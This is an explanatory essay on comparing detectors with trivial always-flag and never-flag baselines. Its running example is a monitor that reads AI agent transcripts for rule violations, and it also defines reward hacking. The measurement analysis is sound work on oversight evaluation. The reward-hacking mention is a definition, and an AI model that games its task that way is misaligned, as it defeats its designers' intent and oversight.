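# Reporting always-detect and never-detect beside precision, recall and F1 in detection studies

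## What a detection study measures, and the two detectors that ignore the evidence

A detection study tests how well a detector separates cases that contain a target from cases that do not. The target may be a lie, a software flaw, a faked photograph, or a reward hack (an AI system scoring well on its task in a way its designers did not intend). Researchers collect test cases whose correct answers they know, run the detector on them, and compare its verdicts with those answers. They summarize the comparison in a few scores, most often precision, recall and F1.

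Always-detect flags every case and never-detect flags none, both without examining the evidence. Neither is worth relying on, but on many test sets one of them gets a score that looks respectable and can match or beat that of a seriously designed detector. Readers can't see this unless the table also includes both detectors' scores.

Suppose a company keeps transcripts of its AI agents' work, and reviewers have read 100 of them and found a rule violation in 70. A monitor, a second program that reads the transcripts and picks out suspicious ones, flags 95 of the 100, and 68 of those flags are correct.

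### The four counts and the scores that come from them

A transcript with a violation is a positive, and a clean transcript is a negative. The monitor's verdicts fall into four groups: 68 true positives (TP, violations that it flagged), 27 false positives (FP, clean transcripts that it flagged), 2 false negatives (FN, violations that it missed) and 3 true negatives (TN, clean transcripts that it let pass). Weather forecasters use plainer names for these counts, which NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, lists as hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections.

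All the usual scores are fractions built from these four numbers.

| Score | What it measures | Formula | Monitor | Flagging all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Recall | share of positives that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.971 | 1.000 |
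| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Specificity | share of negatives that the detector lets pass | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| False-alarm rate | share of negatives that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Recall is also called the detection rate, sensitivity or true-positive rate. Specificity and the false-alarm rate add up to 1, so either can be calculated from the other. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector with high recall but very low precision cannot get a high F1. The base rate is the share of cases in the test set that are positive, here 0.70, and does not depend on the detector.

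The monitor has a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.82, while flagging all 100 transcripts gives 0.70, 1.00 and 0.82. (To four decimal places, F1 is 0.8242 for the monitor and 0.8235 for flagging everything.) Without that comparison, a reader would probably think that the monitor works. But it flagged 27 of the 30 clean transcripts, a false-alarm rate of 90%, so it barely distinguishes violations from clean transcripts. The monitor caught 68 violations by flagging 95 transcripts, and choosing 95 at random would catch 66.5 on average.

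Precision, recall and F1 don't reflect this because none of their formulas includes TN. Suppose the test set gains 970 clean transcripts and the monitor correctly passes every one. TP, FP and FN don't change, so precision, recall and F1 don't either. But the false-alarm rate drops from 27 in 30 to 27 in 1,000. A monitor with that rate would be rather good, yet its F1 is 0.824, the same as that of the nearly useless one. The F1 for flagging everything does change, falling to only 0.12 on the larger set.

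Precision and recall omit TN by design because they come from document search, where more than 99.9% of a collection is usually irrelevant to any given query. A search engine that returned nothing would have near-perfect accuracy, so a score that leaves out correctly ignored documents is much more informative. Sometimes the number of true negatives isn't even known. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, discuss this defence of F1 and accept it only when the count of true negatives is unknown or ill defined. In a test set of 100 labelled transcripts, the count is known, and here it is 3.

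### Two meanings of "false-alarm rate"

The monitor's weakness showed in only one score, the share of negatives that set off an alarm, FP / (FP + TN). Some authors call this the "false-alarm rate", but others use that name for the share of alarms that are false, FP / (FP + TP), or 1 minus precision. For the monitor these are 0.90 and 0.28, respectively, so a reader who assumes the wrong definition will misjudge it.

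Experts also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, a 2007 paper on the warnings of the US National Weather Service, gave a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that only about one warning in four came true. The *Corrigendum* (2009) corrected the term, because the accepted name for that quantity is false alarm *ratio*. It also reported a survey of American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007, which found 26 articles that used one of the two terms, ten of them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The correction recommends that authors state how they calculate their statistics, which takes one line in a methods section.

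From here on, the false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that the detector flags.

### Always-detect and never-detect

Always-detect is the trivial detector that flags every case, and never-detect is the one that flags none. A reference score is the score either one gets on a test set under the same scoring rule as the detector under study. On the 100 transcripts, always-detect has a reference F1 of 0.824. Never-detect has a reference F1 of 0, because it has no true positives, and a reference accuracy of 0.30, the share of transcripts that are clean.

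scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, has for years included a tool for this kind of comparison. Its *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier* "makes predictions that ignore the input features", and the documentation offers it as a simple baseline for more complex classifiers. If the user sets it to give one constant answer, it becomes always-detect or never-detect.

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score, and the researcher picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. A threshold below the lowest score in the test set turns any such detector into always-detect, and a threshold above the highest score turns it into never-detect. A researcher can move the threshold toward one of these extremes without noticing. If the scores carry no information, flagging every case gives the best expected F1. A weak detector tuned for F1 on a mostly positive test set could easily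 end up flagging 95 cases in 100.

### The Finley affair

The first detection study to look poor beside never-detect was published in July 1884. In it, John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, reported an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the experiment and the argument that followed. Twice a day from March to May, Finley used the surface weather map to declare each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado, and as correct only if a funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during the forecast period. He reported accuracy, the percentage of all forecasts that came true, which was 96.6% over the whole experiment.

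Finley printed no table of the four counts. Murphy pools his figures into one, and the trivial detectors' columns follow from it.

| | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado | Always forecasting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (TP) | 28 | 0 | 51 |
| False alarms (FP) | 72 | 0 | 2,752 |
| Misses (FN) | 23 | 51 | 0 |
| Correct negatives (TN) | 2,680 | 2,752 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.04 |

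Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 forecast periods, a base rate just under 2%. Within weeks, critics noticed that a forecaster could therefore score well by never predicting one. In an August letter to *Science* that Ebert and Milne quote, a correspondent who signed as "G." wrote that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and average fully 95%. The geologist G. K. Gilbert followed with a longer reply in the journal that had carried Finley's paper. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, transcribes its opening, where Gilbert attributes the fallacy to treating forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as equally difficult. He wrote that anyone could equal or beat Finley's percentages "without any study of the meteorological record" by predicting no tornado everywhere and always. That strategy is correct for 98.2% of the pooled forecast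 periods.

Never-detect gets every negative right, so it scores TN + FP correct verdicts, while a real detector scores TN + TP. The difference is TP minus FP, so a detector beats never-detect on accuracy exactly when more than half of its alarms are right. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so he got 44 fewer forecasts right than never-detect would have. Gilbert claimed that never-detect did better in each of the periods Finley had published. By Murphy's breakdown, that is true for each month but not for every subset. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of Finley's 10 tornado forecasts came true, and his accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for never-detect.

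Finley could forecast tornadoes better than chance, and Gilbert said that he did not undervalue the work. Ebert and Milne do the calculation that Gilbert introduced in the same reply. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 periods, chance would have given him fewer than 2 hits. He got 28, a little over 15 times the number expected by chance. The monitor in the example above got 68 hits where chance would give 66.5. Finley's false-alarm rate was 72 in 2,752, or 2.6%, against the monitor's 90%. The order reverses if "false-alarm rate" means the share of alarms that were false, which was 72% for Finley and 28% for the monitor. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather-research group, prints the 72% figure as the false alarm ratio.

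A forecaster can also have a decent reason to score below never-detect on accuracy. A missed tornado is usually far worse than a needless warning, so forecasters of severe events tend to warn more often than the events occur, as Finley did with 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes. Accuracy gives both errors the same weight, so such a forecaster can score higher by not warning at all.

Finley does much better on F1. The measure did not exist in 1884, but his counts give a score of 0.37. Always forecasting a tornado scores 0.04, because tornadoes are so rare that nearly all its forecasts are false alarms, and never forecasting one scores zero.

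Replacing accuracy with F1 doesn't remove the effect of the base rate. Gilbert had already found this flaw in his first replacement for Finley's percentage, TP / (TP + FP + FN), a close relative of F1 that always ranks two detectors in the same order. It gave Finley 0.228, but when Gilbert treated "no tornado" as the thing to detect, the same forecasts scored 0.966. He concluded that the ratio falls "far short of a just measure", since it rises and falls with how common the event is. With "no tornado" as the positive class, Finley's F1 is 0.983, which is lower than the 0.991 for always-detect, which now means predicting quiet weather every time. Swapping the labels raised the base rate from 2% to 98% without changing the forecasts or the weather.

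Gilbert also proposed a second measure, which subtracts the hits expected by chance, and the logician C. S. Peirce published a different skill score that November. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle had proposed a score of his own, but by 1888 he was more sceptical of such corrections. According to Murphy, Doolittle thought that the error was averaging over two unlike classes of prediction, and that correcting the average for chance only made its worthlessness harder to see. His complaint is a good argument for printing the four counts, from which readers can work out any score they prefer, though it does not settle which score to use.

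Finley had reports from over 800 stations, but he said that these were too few to cover the districts and that the returns were still incomplete. Some of the 72 false alarms may therefore have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, and some of the 2,680 correct negatives may have been misses. The reviewers who labelled the 100 transcripts may also have missed cases, which would cause the same errors in the counts.

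Which trivial detector scores well depends on the metric and on the base rate of the test set. Never-detect has high accuracy when positives are rare, as tornadoes were. Always-detect has a high F1 when positives are common, as the violations were, because its recall is perfect and its precision equals the base rate. Its accuracy is also high there, at 0.70, and the monitor's 0.71 is only one transcript better. A forecaster with real skill had an F1 of 0.37 and a monitor with almost none had 0.82, so F1 is not a guide to skill without the reference score beside it. Ebert and Milne make the same complaint about F1 and related scores, because one value can mean better than chance on one set of cases and worse than chance on another, and which it means has to be worked out each time.

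## Working out what always-detect and never-detect score on a given test set

The scores of always-detect and never-detect depend only on how many positives and negatives the test set contains, so a reader can calculate them for any published study that gives both numbers, without running either detector.

Always-detect has a recall of 1, and because it flags every case, its precision is the base rate, π. The harmonic mean of the two is

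F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

For the 100 transcripts, this is 1.4 / 1.7, or 0.824.

Some studies report F-beta, a version of F1 that treats recall as β times as important as precision. Its formula is (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), so always-detect scores (1 + β²)π / (1 + β²π). Always-detect scores higher on F2 than on F1 because F2 gives more weight to recall, and lower on F0.5, which gives more weight to precision.

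Other studies report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 for positives and the F1 for negatives. The F1 for negatives is calculated by treating "no violation" as the thing to detect. Always-detect never calls a case negative, so its F1 for negatives is 0 and its macro-F1 is π / (1 + π).

| Base rate π | F1 | F0.5 | F2 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
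| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

(At a base rate of 1 there are no negatives, and the 0.50 counts their undefined F1 as 0.)

An F1 of 0.8 is far above always-detect's score of 0.18 when the base rate is 0.1, but below its score of 0.88 when the base rate is 0.79. *The Dutch Draw* (Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) calculates this reference score for eight public datasets, including Cleveland Heart Disease (0.629, from 139 positives in 303 patients) and Bank Marketing (0.209, from 5,289 positives in 45,211 records). The formula also helps catch mistakes. The paper's text gives Bank Marketing the Cleveland figure of 0.629, but Bank Marketing's base rate is 0.117, and 2 × 0.117 / 1.117 gives 0.209, which matches the paper's table.

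When a detector looks for several things at once, such as five kinds of violation, researchers often use macro-F1 to mean the average of the F1 scores for each label. Always-detect then scores the average of 2π / (1 + π) over the labels, where π is each label's base rate. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, work through a case with two labels, at base rates of 0.5 and 0.1. Flagging everything scores 0.67 on the common label and 0.18 on the rare one, an average of 0.42. Detecting the rare label perfectly while still flagging everything for the common one would raise the average to 0.83, while doing the reverse would raise it only to 0.59. Both labels have the same weight in the average, but most of the room for improvement is in rare labels because always-detect scores lower on them.

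### Never-detect and division by zero

Never-detect has a recall of 0 and an accuracy of 1 − π. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, because it flags nothing. Whether its F1 is defined depends on the formula. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is undefined because precision is, but the version in counts, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), equals 0 because TP is 0 and FN is the number of positives. Lipton and colleagues note the difference, while van de Bijl and colleagues treat F1 as undefined for any detector that flags nothing. The choice hardly matters in practice, because never-detect gets no credit under either convention.

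A test set with no positives is more troublesome. Recall is 0/0 for every detector. F1 is 0 for a detector that raises any false alarms and undefined (0/0) for a perfect detector, which flags nothing.

The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1 score* describes a setting, zero_division, that controls what the function returns when all predictions and all labels are negative. By default, the function returns 0 and raises a warning. The user can instead choose 1 or "not a number" (NaN), which leaves the undefined value out of any average. Version 1.3 added the NaN option.

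The setting can change a study's main result. Suppose a monitor looks for five kinds of violation and gets an F1 of 0.80 on each of the first four. The fifth kind never occurs in the test set, and the monitor never flags it.

| Value used for 0/0 | Monitor's average F1 | Never-detect's average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the default) | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| NaN, left out of the average | 0.80 | 0 |

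The same verdicts can score anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84, depending on the setting. Under the default, the monitor scores 0 on the fifth kind whether it correctly never flags it or flags it in every transcript. With the value set to 1, never-detect scores 0.20 despite flagging nothing. A reference score therefore has to use the same setting as the detector's score, and a paper that averages F1 over labels should state which setting it used.

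Some researchers drop the cases that leave recall undefined. In *MoVa*, a set of datasets and methods for detecting moral values in text, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on scenarios that each offer two actions. The models had to identify which of ten moral rules an action violates. The researchers kept only the actions written to go against the rules, because the alternatives in the unambiguous scenarios violated none, which leaves recall undefined. This is a decent reason not to report F1 for those alternatives. But they also state that without positives there can be no false positives, which is wrong, since a model that flags a harmless action produces one. The false-alarm rate needs only negatives, so the discarded actions would have been well suited to measuring it.

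### Why flagging at random does worse than flagging everything

Some other detectors ignore the evidence as always-detect and never-detect do, such as one that flips a coin for each case or one that flags a fixed share of the cases at random. None of these detectors scores a higher F1 than always-detect on average.

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of positives plus the number of flags. Suppose a detector flags a random share q of M cases. It raises qM flags, of which πqM are correct on average, and there are πM positives. So its expected score is

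F1 = 2πqM / (πM + qM) = 2πq / (π + q)

On the 100 transcripts, flagging 50 at random gives an F1 of 0.58, flagging 70 gives 0.70, flagging 95 gives 0.81 and flagging all of them gives 0.82. F1 rises because each extra random flag adds 2π to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the fraction as long as its current value, 2πq / (π + q), is below 2π. This is true for every q.

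Van de Bijl and colleagues did the same calculation for about twenty measures. Their Dutch Draw detector flags a fixed number of randomly chosen cases. For each measure, they look for how many flagged cases give the best expected score, and they propose that any real detector should beat that score.

| Measure | Best expected score without looking | Share of cases to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the larger of π and 1 − π | all if most cases are positive, none if most are negative |
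| Precision | π | any share above 0 |
| Recall | 1 | all |
| Specificity | 1 | none |
| F-beta | (1 + β²)π / (1 + β²π) | all |
| TP / (TP + FP + FN) | π | all |

The last row is the ratio Gilbert first proposed to replace Finley's percentage. Always forecasting a tornado would have scored 0.018 on this ratio, while Finley scored 0.228. For a few measures, such as balanced accuracy, the expected score is the same whatever share of cases one flags.

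For most measures, the best blind strategy is to flag everything or nothing, or to flag all but one case when flagging everything would leave the measure undefined. One exception is the geometric mean of recall and specificity, which is 0 for both always-detect and never-detect. On a test set with 9 positives and 1 negative, van de Bijl and colleagues find that the best blind strategy is to flag 3 of the 10 cases at random, which scores about 0.40 on average.

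Macro-F1 over positives and negatives is another exception, and a more common one in papers. Random flagging at rate q gets πq / (π + q) from the positives and (1 − π)(1 − q) / (2 − π − q) from the negatives. The sum is largest when q equals π, where it is 0.5 at every base rate. Always-detect never scores above 0.5, and at a base rate of 0.5 it scores only 0.33. A study that reports macro-F1 should therefore include 0.5 as a reference alongside the scores of the two trivial detectors.

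In *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) prove that no blind strategy beats the best Dutch Draw, even one that flags every third case or picks the number of flags by rolling a die. Their theorem covers every measure that doesn't depend on the order of the cases, provided that the test set is in random order. Without the random order the claim would be false, because some fixed pattern of flags happens to match the right answers exactly.

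The proof relies on shuffling the cases. Any two patterns with the same number of flags then have the same expected score, so a blind detector's expected score depends only on how many cases it flags. If a detector varies this number, its expected score is an average of the scores for the different numbers, which can't exceed the best of them. Undefined scores could invalidate the argument, so Pries and colleagues give them the measure's worst possible value.

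They also discuss whether the comparison is fair to real detectors, since choosing the Dutch Draw baseline for accuracy requires knowing whether positives are in the majority. This isn't a problem for F1, because always-detect is the best blind strategy at every base rate and can be chosen without knowing anything about the test set.

### Comparing with random flagging at the base rate

Some papers compare their detector with a chance baseline that is too easy to beat. This baseline assigns labels at random in the same proportions as the true labels, so q equals π and the formula for random flagging reduces to F1 = π.

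Chen and colleagues test whether language models can recognise appeals to liberty in short moral rules of thumb. The base rate is 0.1923, so their random baseline has an F1 of 0.19. Always-detect, which labels every sentence as being about liberty, would get 0.32. A model that scored 0.25 would beat the printed baseline but score below always-detect.

Always-detect's F1 is 2 / (1 + π) times the random detector's, where π is the base rate, so it is nearly twice as high when positives are rare. The absolute gap is largest, at 0.17, when the base rate is about 0.41.

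*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of distorted patterns of thinking in text, draws its random labels in the same way but reports weighted F1, an average of the F1 for each class in which larger classes count for more. With two classes, the random baseline scores π² + (1 − π)². Always naming the larger class scores slightly higher once that class makes up more than about 71% of the cases, for example 0.85 against 0.82 at 90%. On balanced classes, the random labels are the stronger baseline, scoring 0.50 against 0.33.

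A detector that beats random flagging of the same number of cases has a higher detection rate than false-alarm rate on that test set, so it probably has some information about which cases are positive. The monitor narrowly beats random flagging, with an F1 of 0.824 against 0.806 for 95 random flags. The comparison with always-detect instead tests whether someone with no information could have got the same F1.

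Comparing a detector's F1 with that of random flagging at the base rate is a poor test of the detector. Always-detect uses no information about the transcripts, yet it scores 0.82 where random flagging scores 0.70. A cautious detector that flags only 20 of the 100 transcripts, all correctly, has an F1 of 40 / 90, or 0.44, which is well below random flagging.

Predicting the most common class can be a weak reference too. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares published deep-learning models with simple models that the language model Claude Opus 5 built for 36 scientific prediction tasks. The paper scores each simple model on a scale where 0 is a "trivial predictor", such as one that always names the most common class in a classification task, and 1 is the published model.

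Always guessing the majority class is the best blind strategy for accuracy, but not for F1 when positives are in the minority. It then amounts to never-detect, which has an F1 of 0. At a base rate of 0.25, always-detect has an F1 of 0.40. Suppose a simple model scores 0.50 and the published model scores 0.60. Measured from 0, the simple model recovers 83% of the published model's performance, but measured from 0.40 it recovers only half. Ellington and colleagues report a median of 95.5% over tasks with different measures, and it isn't clear how much the choice of trivial predictor affects that figure. But that choice should depend on the measure as well as on the data.

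### How tuning for F1 turns an uninformed detector into always-detect

Researchers often choose the threshold that gives a detector its highest F1. Lipton and colleagues showed that this threshold is half of that highest F1 if the suspicion scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the cases given a score of 0.3 are positive, and so on for other scores.

The reasoning is the same as for random flags. Suppose a detector has flagged its most suspicious cases, and the next has a probability p of being positive. Flagging it adds 2p to the numerator of F1 on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 goes up if 2p is greater than the current F1. The detector should therefore work down its list and stop when p falls below half the F1 it has reached. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. A detector whose best F1 is 0.88 should flag every case with a probability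 above 0.44.

Under this rule, the verdict on a case depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 0.1. The rule flags it if that is the highest probability in the batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the rule doesn't flag the case. This would be strange behaviour in a monitor, because neither the evidence about the case nor the harm from missing it has changed.

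A calibrated detector with no information gives every case the same probability, π. Flagging everything yields an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). The threshold is half of that, π / (1 + π), which is less than π, so the tuned detector flags every case. Lipton and colleagues prove that this happens at any base rate above zero. Tuning a useless detector for F1 should therefore produce always-detect and its score, which may look fine in a table.

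They found the effect in a real system that assigned subject terms to biomedical articles from their titles and abstracts. They chose a threshold for each of the 26,853 possible terms to maximise the F1 averaged over terms. This worked well for common terms such as "Humans", which had a best F1 of 0.92 at a threshold of 0.46. For "Platypus", the system had almost no information, so the best F1 was about 0.0005 and the threshold fell to about 0.0002. The tuned system assigned several such rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of all the test articles. An average over thousands of terms hides this, because the system can do well overall while doing very badly on some terms.

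*Less Is Moral* (2026), which compares several systems for detecting moral themes in text, tunes a separate threshold for each theme before calculating F1. This is fine in itself, but a system with no information about a theme would then tend towards always-detect's score for it. Each theme's tuned F1 should therefore be compared with always-detect's F1 for that theme.

When positives are rare and the tuning set is small, tuning can also go wrong in the opposite direction, toward flagging too few cases. If the highest-scoring case happens to be positive, a threshold that flags only that case can look better than flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues calculate that this can happen when the tuning set has fewer than (1 − π) / π² cases, where π is the base rate. That limit is 90 cases at a base rate of 0.1 and 9,900 at 0.01. In their simulations of a detector with no information, the chosen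 thresholds moved from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing as the base rate fell, even with a million cases per run.

### What it takes to beat always-detect on F1

A real detector has a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f. As shares of all cases, its true positives are πt, its false positives are (1 − π)f, and the positives are π. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2πt / (π + πt + (1 − π)f)

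This is higher than 2π / (1 + π) when t(1 + π) is greater than π + πt + (1 − π)f. Subtracting πt from both sides leaves

t > π + (1 − π)f

or, put in terms of misses,

1 − t < (1 − π)(1 − f)

A detector beats always-detect on F1 when its miss rate is lower than the share of negatives multiplied by its specificity. That product equals TN divided by the number of cases, so readers can check the condition quickly from a table of counts. The share of positives that the detector missed must be smaller than the share of all cases that it correctly let pass. The monitor missed 2 of 70 violations (2.9%) and correctly passed 3 of 100 transcripts (3%), so it narrowly beats always-detect.

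The recall that a detector needs depends mostly on the base rate.

| Base rate π | Recall needed at specificity 1 | At specificity 0.95 | At specificity 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

A detector needs little skill to beat always-detect on F1 when positives are rare. At a base rate of 0.01 and a specificity of 0.95, it needs a recall of only 0.06, and random flagging at the same false-alarm rate gives a recall of 0.05. Always-detect is hard to beat when positives are common. At a base rate of 0.79, even a detector with no false alarms must catch more than 79% of the positives to get a higher F1.

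A selective, useful detector can therefore have a lower F1 than always-detect. On a test set of 1,580 positives and 420 negatives (a base rate of 0.79), a detector with a recall of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95 catches 1,185 positives and raises 21 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms are right. Its F1 is 0.85, and always-detect's is 0.88. Someone who needed to find positives without bothering many innocent people would still choose the detector, since always-detect would raise 420 false alarms on the same cases.

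Changing β moves the bar a long way. The condition for F-beta is

(1 − π)(t − f) > β²π(1 − t)

At a base rate of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.95, a detector needs a recall above 0.51 to beat always-detect on F0.5, above 0.80 on F1 and above 0.94 on F2. The detector in the example therefore beats always-detect on F0.5, by 0.93 to 0.82, but loses to it on F2, by 0.79 to 0.95. On macro-F1, which includes the F1 for negatives, it scores 0.75, against 0.44 for always-detect and 0.50 for random flagging at the base rate.

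## Checking published results against the trivial detectors

Readers can check a published detector against always-detect and never-detect if the paper gives the class sizes and two of the detector's scores, usually precision and recall. With P positives and N negatives in the test set, the four counts are

TP = recall × P

FN = P − TP

FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision

TN = N − FP

If the paper also gives the false-alarm rate, FP is simply that rate times N. The reference scores need only P and N.

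In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,740 samples of Java code, of which 1,415 had a security flaw and 1,325 were safe. Before any training on the task, Qwen3-8B had a recall of 0.8304 and a precision of 0.5375. It therefore caught 0.8304 × 1,415 = 1,175 flaws and missed 240. It also raised 1,175 × 0.4625 / 0.5375 = 1,011 false alarms and correctly passed the other 314 safe samples.

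These counts imply an accuracy of 0.543 and a false-alarm rate of 0.763, which both match the paper. A mismatch can mean a misprint, or that the authors averaged precision and recall over several labels or runs, in which case the formulas don't recover the counts.

Rounding also causes small errors. For the monitor in the first example, the rounded precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.97 give 26 false positives instead of 27.

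Some papers omit the class sizes but give precision, recall and the false-alarm rate. The base rate then follows from the fact that the ratio of correct to false alarms equals the ratio of positives to negatives, multiplied by t / f. Rearranged, this is

π / (1 − π) = precision / (1 − precision) × f / t

For Qwen3-8B, the right-hand side is 1.162 × 0.919 = 1.068, so π, the share of flawed samples in the Java set, is 0.516.

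### A stable F1 while the false-alarm rate reaches 100%

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on code and on its syntax tree, a structured outline that a parser produces. They also fine-tuned the models on flawed and safe samples in C and C++ to see whether the training would carry over to Java.

| Detector | Input | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
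| Qwen, no fine-tuning | code | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.653 |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | tree | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.681 |
| Llama, no fine-tuning | code | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.682 |
| Llama, no fine-tuning | tree | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.681 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on about 3,100 code samples | code | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.688 |
| The same fine-tuned model | tree | 0.723 | 0.583 | 0.637 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on about 70,700 code samples | code | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 |
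| Always-detect (calculated) | either | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 |

The paper's results table has no row for always-detect, but 1,415 of the 2,740 samples are flawed, so its F1 would be 2 × 1,415 / (1,415 + 2,740), or 0.681. Without fine-tuning, three of the four combinations of model and input score 0.681 or 0.682 while flagging at least 99.4% of the safe code. Llama on plain code flagged every flawed sample and left 8 safe ones unflagged, so its F1 was 0.001 higher than always-detect's. On syntax trees it left only two samples unflagged, and the counts show that both were flawed.

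Qwen on plain code is the most selective of the four detectors. Its F1 is lower than always-detect's because the share of flaws it missed (17%) is larger than the share of all samples it correctly let pass (11%).

Fine-tuning on the larger set raised Qwen's F1 from 0.653 to 0.681, even though the model had stopped distinguishing safe code from flawed code. After two passes through the training data, it flagged every sample. Chen, Wang and colleagues suspect that it had memorised surface features of C and C++, such as function names, and treated anything similar in Java as a flaw. They report the false-alarm rate throughout and conclude that F1 is unreliable for this kind of test.

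The detector ranked last by F1, at 0.637, is the best in the table at telling flawed code from safe code. Its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for Qwen without fine-tuning and zero for the model that flags everything. The detector is still a poor tool, since it flags 58% of safe code and misses more than a quarter of the flaws.

The same check helps with breakdowns by type of flaw. The set has 36 flawed and 31 safe samples for insecure cookies. Qwen's F1 on them rose from 0.154 to 0.729 after fine-tuning on the smaller set, apparently the largest improvement in the study. Always-detect scores 0.699 on the same samples, so flagging every sample would have achieved nearly all of the gain. The fine-tuned model flagged 25 of the 31 safe samples. On trust-boundary violations, its F1 rose from 0.365 to 0.778, which is below always-detect's 0.794.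 Chen, Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from recall and false-alarm rates, and attribute both gains to the model flagging code more readily.

### A benchmark where always-detect would come fourth of 37

Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran 36 detectors of faked images on the same 100 pictures, 79 fake and 21 authentic. Five were commercial services, seven were general-purpose models that accept images, and 24 were open-source detectors. The researchers deliberately chose difficult pictures, such as face swaps that leave the rest of a real photograph untouched.

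The paper's overview figure lists always-fake with an accuracy of 79% and an F1 of 0.88. The paper ranks detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which always-fake scores zero. But its leaderboard also has an F1 column and no row for always-fake, so a reader who goes straight there can't compare the detectors' F1 scores with that of always-fake. The table below adds the trivial detectors to a selection of the results.

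| Detector | F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend (commercial) | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.143 |
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 0.898 | 0.835 | 0.095 |
| dima806 (open-source) | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| Always-fake | 0.883 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GLM-5.2 (general-purpose) | 0.830 | 0.899 | 1.000 |
| Gemini (general-purpose) | 0.678 | 0.519 | 0.048 |
| TruthScan (commercial) | 0.523 | 0.354 | 0.000 |
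| DeCLIP (open-source) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Never-fake | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Only three of the 36 detectors have a higher F1 than always-fake. One of these, dima806, does so by labelling every picture fake except two authentic ones.

GLM-5.2 ranks fifth of the 36 detectors by F1 but 33rd by the Matthews coefficient. Its specificity is zero, so it labelled all 21 authentic pictures fake. Its recall implies that it caught 71 of the 79 fakes and labelled the other eight authentic, so every picture it labelled authentic was fake. Always-fake has the same false alarms and no misses, so it is better than GLM-5.2 however the two errors are weighted.

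At the standard threshold, DeCLIP labels every picture authentic, as never-detect does, so its accuracy of 0.21 is the share of authentic pictures. The leaderboard lists its precision as 0.000, but that precision is undefined (0/0).

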